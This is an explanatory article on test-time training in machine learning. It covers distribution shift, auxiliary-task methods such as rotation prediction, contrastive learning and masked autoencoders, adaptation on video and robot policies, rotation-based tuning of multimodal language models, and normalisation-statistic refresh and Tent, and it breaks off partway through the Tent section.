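# Test-Time Training: Adapting a Model's Weights to the Input Instead of Relying on Zero-Shot Generalisation

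## Frozen models, changing inputs and the idea of training at test time

In test-time training, a machine-learning model keeps learning after deployment from the inputs it receives. Ordinarily, engineers fit a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, on a training set and then freeze them, so the model uses the same weights for every later input. Test-time training instead adjusts some of the weights slightly when a new input arrives, and the model uses the adjusted weights to make its prediction. Usually nobody yet knows the right answer for that input, so the learning signal has to come from something else.

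Electricity forecasting shows why adapting a model after training can be useful. Grid operators predict demand from the calendar and the weather, using models trained on past years. When France went into lockdown in spring 2020, non-essential businesses closed and these models began to forecast badly. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes this failure and updates the models as new demand readings come in, using fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimates after each observation. Errors fell significantly compared with the traditional models.

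Image classifiers can fail when the quality of an image changes but the scene does not. To create ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered the validation photographs of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of object. They applied 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, imitating problems such as noise in low light, blur from movement, fog and frost on the lens. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) cites figures for ResNet-50, an old network that researchers still use for comparison, which classifies 76.1% of the clean ImageNet images correctly and 18% of the corrupted ones. The size of the drop depends on the corruption. On Gaussian noise at the middle severity, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, measured an accuracy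 of 27.6%.

Subtler changes also reduce accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 small images whose makers followed the recipe for the older CIFAR-10 test set as closely as they could. People score equally well on both sets. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary classifier had an error rate of 8.9% on the old set and 17.4% on the new one.

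The usual remedy is to train on a wider range of data and hope that it covers the deployment conditions. But robustness to one kind of damage often does not transfer to another, as *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) points out, and there are too many combinations of possible conditions to cover. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) adds that a frozen model has to be good at every input it might receive, which limits how good it can be at any particular one, "but only one future is actually going to happen". This argument about capacity is strongest for small models. The same paper observes that large models tend to run short of relevant data before they run short of capacity, and for them the argument for training at test time is that a new input carries information about its own conditions.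 Broad training does shrink the problem, so test-time training has to outperform a large pretrained model in zero-shot use, where the model is applied to a new task or data source with its weights unchanged.

### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The joint probability $p(x,y)$ of an input $x$ and its right answer $y$ can be written as $p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$, the probability of the answer given the input times the probability of the input, or as $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

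In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation of input to answer, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Sreeram and colleagues give the example of wildfire smoke that turns a scene orange, so that familiar objects look different but are still the same objects. ImageNet-C is an example of covariate shift, and most of the research on adaptation deals with this kind. In label shift, the frequencies of the answers, $p(y)$, change, but the inputs for each answer look the same as before. For example, a disease may become more common in a screened population while scans of diseased patients look no different. In the third kind, often called concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes. During the lockdown, for example, demand on a Tuesday differed from demand on a Tuesday with the same temperature a year earlier.

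This last case limits what any method can do with unlabelled inputs. If the input distribution stays exactly the same and only the correct answers change, a method that computes its update from the inputs alone will make the same update as if nothing had changed. To adapt, it needs to observe some outcomes. A demand forecaster can do this because the meter soon records the true demand, but an image classifier in the field generally cannot.

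The kind of shift also depends on which inputs the model receives. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) describes two ways to correct load-forecasting models whose forecasts were wrong during the lockdown: fine-tuning them on new observations, and adding data on how much people were moving around. Once movement is an input, part of what looked like a change in the relation between inputs and load shows up as a change in the inputs, and very few lockdown observations are enough to calibrate the correction.

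The timing of a change in the inputs matters as well as its kind. Inputs may drift, as when a sensor slowly degrades. Sun and colleagues simulated drift by adding noise to a sequence of CIFAR-10 images and steadily raising its strength from the mildest level to the most severe. A regime shift is an abrupt and lasting change in the process that generates the data. Updating the model on recent inputs suits drift, because the next input resembles the last few, but right after a regime shift, recent inputs are a poor guide to the next ones.

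The lockdown lowered electricity load abruptly, but only for a while. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) treats it as a temporary break, and a model given the lockdown dates in hindsight estimated the drop at 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany. In April 2020, nobody could be sure that the drop would be temporary. A forecaster has to adapt quickly or it will miss such a break altogether, and then it has to adapt back when the break ends.

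### The general procedure

Most methods of test-time training follow the same steps.

1. Take the input $x$, or a small batch of inputs.
2. Build a proxy loss $\ell(x;\theta)$, a training loss that one can compute from the input and the weights $\theta$ without the true answer.
3. Take one or a few gradient steps on a chosen subset $\phi$ of the weights: $\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x;\theta)$.
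4. Predict with the updated weights.
5. Discard the update, or keep it for the next input.

The gradient $\nabla_\phi\,\ell$ gives, for each weight in $\phi$, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. Ordinary training repeats this update many times over a large dataset. Sun and colleagues make ten updates at a learning rate of 0.001, on randomly cropped and flipped copies of a single image. Some methods swap steps 3 and 4 to save time. In *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), the model predicts on the current batch first, and the update takes effect from the next one.

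Where does a proxy loss come from? One source is self-supervision, which means making a training task out of the input itself: hide part of an image and have the model fill it in, for instance, so that the hidden part serves as the label. Another is the model's own output. A classifier assigns a probability $p_c$ to each class $c$, and the entropy of those probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

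measures how undecided the output is. With two classes, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 split has 0.06 (in natural logarithms). Tent lowers the entropy of the predictions, which pushes the model towards confident answers. In every case the proxy is a bet that the weight change which lowers it will also lower the true error, and at the moment of updating nobody can check.

The choice of weights matters because a model with millions of adjustable numbers can easily fit one input in a useless way. Sun and colleagues update the earlier layers of the network, which extract features. Many methods restrict themselves to the normalisation layers. Such a layer keeps the signals inside a network on a common scale, by subtracting a mean $\mu$ from each signal and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

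$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

In Wang and colleagues' networks $\gamma$ and $\beta$ make up less than 1% of the parameters.

A common choice for large language models is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With rank 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, and together they hold about 262,000 numbers, less than 2% of the number in $W$. Removing $A$ and $B$ restores the original model exactly.

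### Resetting or carrying on

Methods differ at step 5. In episodic adaptation, the system restores the source model, the model as it was when training ended, after each input. A bad update then spoils only one prediction, but the model gains nothing from earlier inputs. In online adaptation, the updated weights carry over, so each input benefits from those before it. Sun and colleagues tried both. Their online version needs only one gradient step per image, compared with ten for the episodic version. On badly corrupted ImageNet images, its accuracy had risen markedly after 10,000 images and was still rising towards the end of the 50,000. The test conditions favoured online adaptation, since all the images in a run had the same type and severity of corruption.

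Carrying weights over from one input to the next also carries over errors. At worst, the model collapses and assigns almost every input to a few classes. There are compromises between resetting after every input and never resetting, such as resetting after each batch, document or patient. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, note that many experiments reset the model before each new type of shift. This makes a method look somewhat better than it would in real use, where there is no signal that conditions have just changed.

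### Neighbouring approaches and names

Test-time training is one of several ways to handle new data. Another is in-context learning, which puts examples or history in the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged.

| Approach | Data it needs, beyond the trained model | When weights change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot use | Only the input | Never | No change |
| In-context learning | Examples or history, placed in the input | Never | No change; the examples have an effect only while they are in the input |
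| Fine-tuning before deployment | Usually labelled examples of the new task or conditions | Once, before use | Until someone retrains the model |
| Test-time adaptation (TTA), the whole family | Test inputs, usually unlabelled | During use; some methods alter only statistics, stored examples or the input itself | One input, one batch or the rest of the stream |
| Test-time training (TTT), the part of TTA that uses gradient steps | The test input or data derived from it; some methods also need an extra task in the original training | During use, before or while predicting | One input if episodic, the rest of the stream if online |

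The terminology varies across the literature, which already included more than 400 papers when Xiao surveyed it in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). Wang and colleagues reserve "test-time training" for methods that change the original training to prepare for later updates. They call their own approach "fully test-time adaptation" because it works on any suitable trained model. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liang, He and Tan use "test-time adaptation" for all these methods, including those that make several passes over a complete unlabelled test set before giving any answers. Niu and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, prefer "test-time learning" as the general term and treat adaptation as one type of it.

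Tandon and colleagues use "test-time training" as the broadest term, for any training that sets up a learning problem from an individual test instance. This includes the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model on a single scientific problem for 50 steps of reinforcement learning, using a score for each attempted solution as the training signal.

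From here on, TTT means updating a model's weights by gradient steps on the test input, or on data derived from it, before or during prediction, whether or not the original training prepared the model for this. TTA means the wider family, which also includes changes made without gradients. Tent therefore counts as TTT here, although Wang and colleagues label it differently.

It helps to distinguish training from gradient-free changes because the latter can account for much of the improvement. When conditions change, the old values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in the normalisation layers no longer fit, but one can recompute them from the test inputs. On the most severely corrupted version of CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that this alone cut the error from the frozen model's 40.8% to 17.3%. Tent, which adds gradient steps on $\gamma$ and $\beta$, reached 14.3%. Anyone who compared Tent only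 with the frozen model would attribute to training a gain that came mostly from recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

### Where the idea came from

Fitting a model to each new input is an older idea than deep learning. Tandon and colleagues trace it to locally weighted regression in the 1970s and to what Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik called local learning in 1992. The method finds the training examples most similar to the new input, fits a model to those alone, and uses it to predict. For example, a single straight line fits a curve badly, but a new line fitted around each query point can follow the curve closely. The labelled training set must be available for every prediction and must contain examples similar to the input.

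Vapnik also argued for transduction, in which a learner that needs labels only for particular test points infers them directly, using the unlabelled points themselves, without first solving the harder problem of finding a rule for all possible inputs. Sun and colleagues say that they share this philosophy but that their method has little in common with the classical transductive algorithms. They describe a 2018 method for sharpening images as a closer precedent. It trains on the test image by shrinking it and learning to undo the shrinking.

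Their own contribution, in 2019, was to apply this to recognition under distribution shift, using a single unlabelled image and no neighbouring examples. The network is first trained on two tasks, classifying the object and predicting how far the image has been rotated. At test time, only the rotation task is used to update the weights. On CIFAR-10.1, error fell from 17.4% for the standard frozen classifier to 15.9%. Nearly half of that improvement came from learning the extra task in advance, since a network trained on both tasks but frozen at test time reached 16.7%.

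## Learning from an auxiliary task on the test input

The 2019 rotation method became the template for a family of methods that pair a main task, such as naming the object in a photograph, with an auxiliary task that needs no human labels. Training on the auxiliary task at test time improves performance on the main task if both depend on the same features.

### One encoder, two heads

Sun and colleagues build a Y-shaped network. The stem is an encoder, the layers that turn an image into features, and the two branches are heads with their own layers. The main head classifies the object in the image. The self-supervised head takes the features of an image rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predicts the angle of rotation.

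Call the weights of the encoder, the main head and the self-supervised head $\theta_e$, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_s$. Before deployment, Sun and colleagues train all three together on $n$ labelled images, adding the two losses:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_e,\theta_m)+\ell_s(x_i;\theta_e,\theta_s)\Big].$$

At test time a single image $x$ arrives without a label, so only the second loss is available. Starting from the trained weights, they minimise it over the encoder:

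$$\theta_e^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta_e}\ \ell_s(x;\theta_e,\theta_s).$$

The unchanged main head then predicts from the updated encoder's features. The earlier joint training gives the two heads shared features, so a change made for one can carry over to the other.

The main test used ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, its counterpart for CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over the 15 corruption types at the highest severity.

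| Model | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, trained on recognition only | 34.6 | 13.4 |
| Frozen, trained on both tasks | 33.3 | 14.4 |
| Episodic: ten steps on each image, then reset | 31.0 | 16.4 |
| Online: one step per image, weights carried over | 20.4 | 33.7 |

The second row is the right baseline for measuring the effect of the update. Training on one image at a time (episodic updates) gained about two points over it on each set. The large gains came from the online version, which learned from thousands of images with the same corruption. On ImageNet with Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 2.1% for the jointly trained frozen model to 3.1% with episodic updates and 26.3% with online ones. With glass blur, even the online version stayed at 6.6%, level with the frozen models. The networks had only 26 and 18 layers, so the absolute numbers are now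 of historical interest.

Sun and colleagues also compared the online version with a method that had access to every unlabelled test image during its original training. The online version did better on 13 of the 15 corruptions, although it had less information at every point. Their explanation is that the other method has to find features that work for both clean and corrupted images, while online updates can discard features that are useful only for clean images.

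### When an auxiliary step lowers the main loss

Nothing in the procedure guarantees that better rotation guesses lead to better object recognition. Sun and colleagues give a condition under which they do. For a small step $\eta$ down the auxiliary gradient, the main loss changes approximately as

$$\ell_m(\theta-\eta\nabla\ell_s)\ \approx\ \ell_m(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell_m,\nabla\ell_s\rangle .$$

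The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the component-by-component products of the two gradients. If it is positive, the gradients point in broadly the same direction and the step lowers the main loss.

Suppose a model has two weights, its main loss has gradient $(3,1)$, and it takes a gradient step of size 0.01 on the auxiliary loss. If the auxiliary gradient is $(1,2)$, its inner product with the main gradient is $3\times1+1\times2=5$, and the main loss falls by about $0.01\times5=0.05$. If the auxiliary gradient is $(-1,1)$, the inner product is $-3+1=-2$, and the main loss rises by about 0.02. The auxiliary loss falls in both cases, so monitoring it would not reveal whether the main loss rose or fell.

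The step has to be small because the approximation ignores curvature. If the slope of the main loss changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, curvature can add at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\beta\lVert\nabla\ell_s\rVert^2$ to the main loss. In the first example, with $\beta=10$, this is at most 0.0025 at a step of 0.01, but at a step of 0.2 it can reach 1.0, enough to cancel the whole gain. The formal theorem covers convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) whose gradients are never longer than some $G$. If the inner product exceeds $\epsilon$, one step of size $\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ is certain to lower the main loss.

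Deep networks do not have convex losses, so Sun and colleagues tested the idea experimentally. They used 75 test sets, one for each corruption at each severity, and computed the main gradient from the true labels. The average inner product on a test set correlated with the improvement from TTT at 0.93 for the episodic version and 0.89 for the online one. This is good evidence that the improvement depends on gradient alignment, but the inner product can't be used to decide whether to update on a particular image, because computing the main gradient requires the label.

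Rotation prediction works less well as an auxiliary task when an image's orientation is too easy or too hard to determine. On video frames showing seven CIFAR-10 classes, episodic updates raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but left airplanes at 70.2%. Most of the airplane frames had black bars on two sides, which reveal the angle regardless of the object. Even people often cannot tell whether a picture showing only a plane in the sky has been rotated. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* identifies a similar problem with photographs taken from above, such as those of frogs and lizards, where every orientation looks equally plausible. On five such ImageNet classes, rotation training reduced accuracy.

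### Contrastive learning and feature alignment

Under a large distribution shift, the auxiliary update can hurt performance on the main task. Liu, Kothari and colleagues showed this in *TTT++* (2021) using points on a plane arranged in two interlocking crescents. The main task was to identify a point's crescent, and the auxiliary task was to say on which side of a straight line it lay. A small network solved both with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then moved and rotated all the points in 150 different set-ups. Plain TTT coped with mild shifts but did worse as the shifts grew. In one severe case, it moved the boundary between the classes further from its correct position. This can happen because the encoder can solve the auxiliary task by moving features anywhere on the correct side of the auxiliary head's boundary, including to places where the main head misclassifies them.

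Their first remedy is to keep the features where the main head expects them. After training, they store the mean $\mu$ of the training features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together. At test time they add a penalty for departing from these:

$$\ell_s+\lambda\left(\lVert\mu-\mu'\rVert^2+\lVert\Sigma-\Sigma'\rVert_F^2\right),$$

where $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$ come from recent test inputs and $\lambda$ sets the strength. (The full method applies the penalty twice, at the output of the encoder and at the output of the auxiliary head.) In the severe crescent case, accuracy rose from 50% before adaptation to 93%. Estimating a covariance takes many images, so the system keeps a queue of features from recent batches. On foggy CIFAR-100 images in batches of 64, a queue of 16 batches cut the error from 40.3% to 36.0%.

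The second remedy replaces rotation with contrastive learning. The system makes two randomly altered copies of each image in a batch and trains the network to give the two copies similar features and to keep them apart from the copies of other images. For a matching pair with projected features $h_i$ and $h_j$, the loss is

$$\ell_s=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_k)/\tau)},$$

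where sim measures how closely two feature vectors point the same way and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates near misses from distant ones.

The case for changing the task comes from an extreme scenario. Suppose that long training at test time strips the features of everything except the auxiliary label $s$. If the features stay aligned, Liu and colleagues show that accuracy on the main classes $c$ becomes

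$$\sum_s P(s)\sum_c P(c\mid s)^2 .$$

If the auxiliary label makes one of two classes 90% likely, accuracy is $0.81+0.01=82\%$. If it leaves the two classes equally likely, accuracy is 50%. A randomly chosen rotation angle carries no information about the class, so with ten equally common classes accuracy would fall to chance, 10%. In *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Lu and Nemati (2025) reach a similar conclusion for intensive-care records, with an error bound that tightens as the auxiliary label gives more information about the main label.

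The results with ResNet-50 bear out both remedies. The numbers are error rates in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 29.1 | 12.1 |
| Recomputed normalisation statistics | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| Rotation | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Tent | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| Contrastive learning | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Contrastive learning with alignment | 9.8 | 9.5 |

On the artificial corruptions, recomputing the normalisation statistics closed most of the gap. On CIFAR-10.1, whose images differ from the originals in subtle natural ways, both this step and Tent worsened performance, and only the auxiliary tasks helped. Alignment contributed more when the shift was larger. On a benchmark with computer-generated training images and real test images, contrastive learning reduced the frozen model's error from 58.7% to 25.7%, and adding alignment reduced it to 22.5%.

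However, the method no longer works from a single image. It needs batches, a queue and statistics saved from training. A mean and covariance also describe a complicated set of features only roughly. The theory also assumes that the classes are as common at test time as they were in training. If their frequencies change (label shift), the features should have a different mean, and the penalty would pull them towards the wrong one.

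Later work has tried other ways to bring the two tasks together. *CTA* (2025) aligns a contrastively trained encoder with a separately trained classifier, then freezes the classifier and updates the whole encoder on the contrastive loss at test time. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, it reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for TTT++ and 26.9% without adaptation. On impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over the image, its lead over TTT++ was less than one percentage point.

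### Filling in missing patches

Masked reconstruction made learning from one image practical again. A masked autoencoder cuts an image into patches, often 196, hides about three quarters of them at random and learns to fill in the missing pixels. The task suits almost any photograph, since neighbouring parts of an image are related whichever way up it is. Reconstruction still helped on the five classes where rotation did harm.

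Gandelsman and colleagues changed both the auxiliary task and how the model is trained before test time. They took an encoder already trained to reconstruct masked images, froze it, and trained a main head for recognition on its features. They avoided the usual fine-tuning of encoder and head together because it gives the encoder features that only recognition uses, and a few reconstruction steps at test time erase them. For each test image, the system takes 20 gradient steps on differently masked copies, makes its prediction from the unmasked image, and restores its original weights.

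TTT raised average accuracy on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions from 32.1% for the frozen model to 43.3%. The best frozen alternative in the comparison, a model with ordinary fine-tuning, scored 34.4%. TTT's gain was about 19 points on images with elastic distortion but only 3.4 on images with reduced contrast. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and origami, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 38.9%. Both the TTT and frozen models were trained without random changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness, because these overlap with the benchmark's corruptions, but a frozen model in real use would normally have the benefit of such training.

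A simplified linear model explains why one image can be enough to improve on a frozen model. Suppose that the answer depends on the main direction in which the training inputs vary, given by their covariance $\Sigma$, and that a corruption rotates every input. The frozen model now measures along the wrong direction. The adapted model takes its direction from a mixture,

$$M(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\tilde{x}\tilde{x}^{\top},$$

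where $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted test input. With $\alpha=0$ this is the frozen model, which is biased towards conditions that no longer hold. With $\alpha=1$ it relies on one noisy example and forgets its training. Gandelsman and colleagues prove that some value above zero beats the frozen model on average, though the proof does not say which value.

In practice, the number and size of the gradient steps play the role of $\alpha$, and they can't be tuned on a single unlabelled image. With AdamW, the optimiser normally used to train these autoencoders, accuracy fell if adaptation went on too long. With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy was still improving after 20 steps, so the researchers chose it. Reconstruction is also not necessarily related to the main task. Adapting by reconstruction raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points when the task was to classify gender in American school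 portraits spanning a century.

### Video and the value of forgetting

Successive video frames resemble each other, so a model can learn from the last few frames as well as the current one. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, test this on segmentation, the task of assigning the pixels of an image to objects or categories. They first train a network on labelled still images, both to segment them and to reconstruct masked parts of them. On a video, the weights carry over from frame to frame, and before each prediction the network takes one gradient step on the reconstruction task, using a batch drawn from the latest 16 frames, a span of 1.6 seconds.

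They compared this with a version that trains on the entire video before predicting anything, and even let that version stop at whichever step gave the best test score. They tested on KITTI-STEP, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, and COCO Videos, three five-minute recordings filmed by a person walking around. Instance segmentation outlines each object separately, and panoptic segmentation also labels the background. Higher scores are better.

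| Method | COCO Videos, instance | COCO Videos, panoptic | KITTI-STEP test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 16.7 | 13.9 | 52.5 |
| Trained on each frame, then reset | 35.4 | 20.1 | 52.5 |
| Trained on the whole video first | 33.6 | 19.6 | 51.2 |
| Online, latest 16 frames | 37.6 | 21.7 | 54.3 |

Training on the current frame alone provides about nine tenths of the instance segmentation gain on COCO Videos, but none of the 1.8-point gain on the KITTI-STEP street scenes, which depends entirely on carrying information between frames. Tent raised the panoptic score on COCO Videos slightly, from 13.9 to 14.6, but did not improve instance segmentation there or results on KITTI-STEP. The large gain on COCO Videos was measured on only three recordings, though the researchers chose every setting on KITTI-STEP and ran COCO Videos once.

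Training on the whole video lost because old frames are often about something else. Wang and colleagues give the example of a camera inside a lecture hall. A frame from one second ago shows the same hall and provides useful extra data, while a frame from twenty seconds ago shows the corridor outside. Their analysis turns this into a trade-off. If the window holds $k$ frames, the bound on the excess error is proportional to

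$$k^2\beta^2\delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Here $\delta$ is an upper bound on how much the picture changes from one frame to the next, $\beta$ is how strongly the main loss responds to such changes, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gap between the auxiliary and main gradients. The first term is the bias from outdated frames, and the second is noise, which averages out over more frames. The best window length is proportional to $(\sigma^2/\beta^2\delta^2)^{1/3}$. If the scene changes twice as fast, the window shrinks to about 63% of its former length.

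The derivation assumes that the auxiliary gradient equals the main gradient plus zero-mean random noise. A consistently misleading auxiliary task would break that assumption. How well an auxiliary task stays aligned with the main task over a long stream is a separate problem. The method also relies on smooth change between frames. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the frames of each KITTI-STEP video, online training performed worse than the frozen model.

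### Adapting a policy that controls a robot

An agent that acts on camera images also receives a stream of inputs, and its own actions give it labels that a passive classifier lacks. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) use these images and actions to adapt a policy, the network that chooses an agent's actions. They train the policy by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for success to guide the updates. Rewards are easy to compute in a simulator but often impractical to measure in the field, so the policy has to learn without them after deployment.

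The design is again an encoder with two heads. One head chooses the action. The other solves an inverse-dynamics task: from the features of the images before and after a move, it predicts the action that came between them,

$$L=\ell\big(a_t,\ \pi_s(\pi_e(s_t),\pi_e(s_{t+1}))\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the image at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, $\pi_e$ the encoder and $\pi_s$ the auxiliary head. The agent has just taken the action, so the answer is on record. Predicting the next features from the action would be a worse choice, because an encoder that produced the same features for every image would solve that task perfectly. At deployment the system takes one gradient step per time step and keeps the updated weights until the episode ends. For a navigation task in a maze with a small set of discrete actions, where inverse dynamics is less challenging, the researchers used rotation.

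In simulation, Hansen and colleagues changed the colours of the agent and its surroundings. The adapting policy scored higher on all nine control tasks than the same jointly trained policy kept frozen, for example 468 against 406 at making a two-legged figure walk and 563 against 471 at catching a ball in a cup. On several tasks the gain was smaller than the spread between training runs. Domain randomisation, which trains a frozen policy on many random colour schemes in advance, did better than adaptation on three of the nine tasks, including walking, where it scored 594, so training for the right kind of change in advance can work better than adapting to it. When the episodes were made ten times longer, the policies showed no sign of breaking down, and the walking score was 5,505 with adaptation and 3,830 without.

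They also moved policies for reaching and pushing from the simulator to a real Kinova robot arm with an uncalibrated camera. The six test environments included one with constantly changing disco lights. Across simulated and real tests, adaptation improved results in 31 of 36 environments and outperformed domain randomisation in most of them.

A later method, from *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026), uses rewards again. It trains an agent's world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action, on the episode in progress, then uses the predictions to improve the policy. Half of every training batch comes from the original training data, to prevent overfitting to the few new observations. The method freezes the image encoder, which Hansen and colleagues update, because the maze's layout changes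 while its appearance stays the same. In the largest two-dimensional maze, the best agent's score rose from 171.6 to 244.3, compared with 201.0 for a human player. In the smallest, where the agent was already near the optimum, the score did not change.

### Rotation returns in multimodal language models

*Learning from Another Angle* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies rotation prediction to language models that accept images. Its method, RoTTT, needs no second head and no preparation during the original training, because a language model can output the angle as text.

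For each question about an image, the system makes a copy turned by up to 45 degrees and gives the model both versions. The model is trained to output a short structured text giving the direction of the turn, a coarse range (small, medium or large) and the exact angle in degrees. The loss is the usual language-modelling loss, the negative log-probability of each token in the correct text. The system takes eight gradient steps on LoRA matrices of rank 8 in all layers, and the adapted model then answers the original question about the unturned image. The next question starts from the source model again.

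All four models tested, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, improved on all five benchmarks, but mostly by very little. The largest gain was on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions, where LLaVA-NeXT-7B rose from 42.6 to 44.6. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so two points correspond to between four and five of them. On MMStar, which has 1,500 questions, the gains of 0.20 to 0.80 points amount to 3 to 12 more correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 2,327 to 2,329 on MME, which adds up scores for perception and reasoning.

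The gains are also sensitive to the settings. When LLaVA-NeXT-7B had to predict only the angle, without the direction and range, it scored 1,788 on MME, the same as the frozen model. With rank 4 instead of 8 it also scored 1,788, compared with 1,811 for the chosen design. Liu and colleagues ran these comparisons on two of the benchmarks from their main results, which may inflate the final scores.

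Most of these tests use standard benchmark images, so they provide little evidence about distribution shift. The exception is a test with blurred images. Under one type of blur, adaptation raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's MM-Vet score from 55.0 to 55.4, a smaller gain than the 0.7 points on clear images. Adapting that model to the 1,500 MMStar questions took 18.1 GPU-hours, or about 43 seconds of GPU time per question, and produced 12 more correct answers.

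## Learning from the model's own predictions

Many deployed classifiers come only as trained weights, without the training data or a second head for an auxiliary task. Such a model can still adapt by learning from its own predictions or from the statistics of its internal activations on the test inputs.

### Refreshing the normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation, used in most older convolutional image networks, normalises each channel of a layer with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. During training, the network computes these from each batch of images. After deployment, it normally uses fixed values averaged over the training set. Fog or sensor noise shifts the channels' statistics away from those values, so later layers receive signals outside their training range. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from a batch of foggy images brings the signals back into range.

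A small batch gives unreliable estimates. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix the old and new statistics. With $n$ test images,

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,$$

where $\mu_s$ is the training mean and $\mu_t$ the test mean, and the variance follows the same rule. $N$ acts as a number of imaginary training images. With $N=16$, a single test image gets a weight of 1/17, or about 6%, and a batch of 64 gets 80%.

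The frozen ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of images correctly, averaged over all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C. Recomputing the statistics on batches of eight raised this to 48.6%, and using all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity raised it to 50.7%. Most of the improvement needed no more than 32 images. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) found that statistics from the first batch of a given corruption worked almost as well for all later batches.

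This suggests that the corrupted images still contained the features the network relies on, but shifted and rescaled. The correction works when the shift affects every image in a batch in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruptions and severities together, refreshing the statistics cut the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The error also stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Without a systematic shift, refreshing the statistics only adds noise. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected using ImageNet's original method, Nado and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 62.0% to 58.3%.

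Large-scale pretraining can remove the benefit of refreshing the normalisation statistics. Schneider and colleagues tested this on ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, using an error scale on which the older network AlexNet scores 100. Refreshing reduced the error from 66.6 to 56.7 for a version trained on ImageNet alone. A version of the same size pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images scored 51.7 without refreshing, already better than the refreshed ImageNet version, and 51.6 with it. For a bigger pretrained version, refreshing raised the error from 45.7 to 47.3. Vision transformers, which have largely replaced convolutional networks, typically use layer normalisation. It computes its statistics separately for each input, so there are no stored values to refresh.

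### Tent and the entropy loss

Tent adds gradient steps to the refresh. It needs batches of unlabelled inputs and a classifier that outputs probabilities. After discarding the training values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, it repeats the following loop:

1. Pass a batch through the network, computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from that batch, and output the predictions.
2. Average the entropy of the predictions over the batch.
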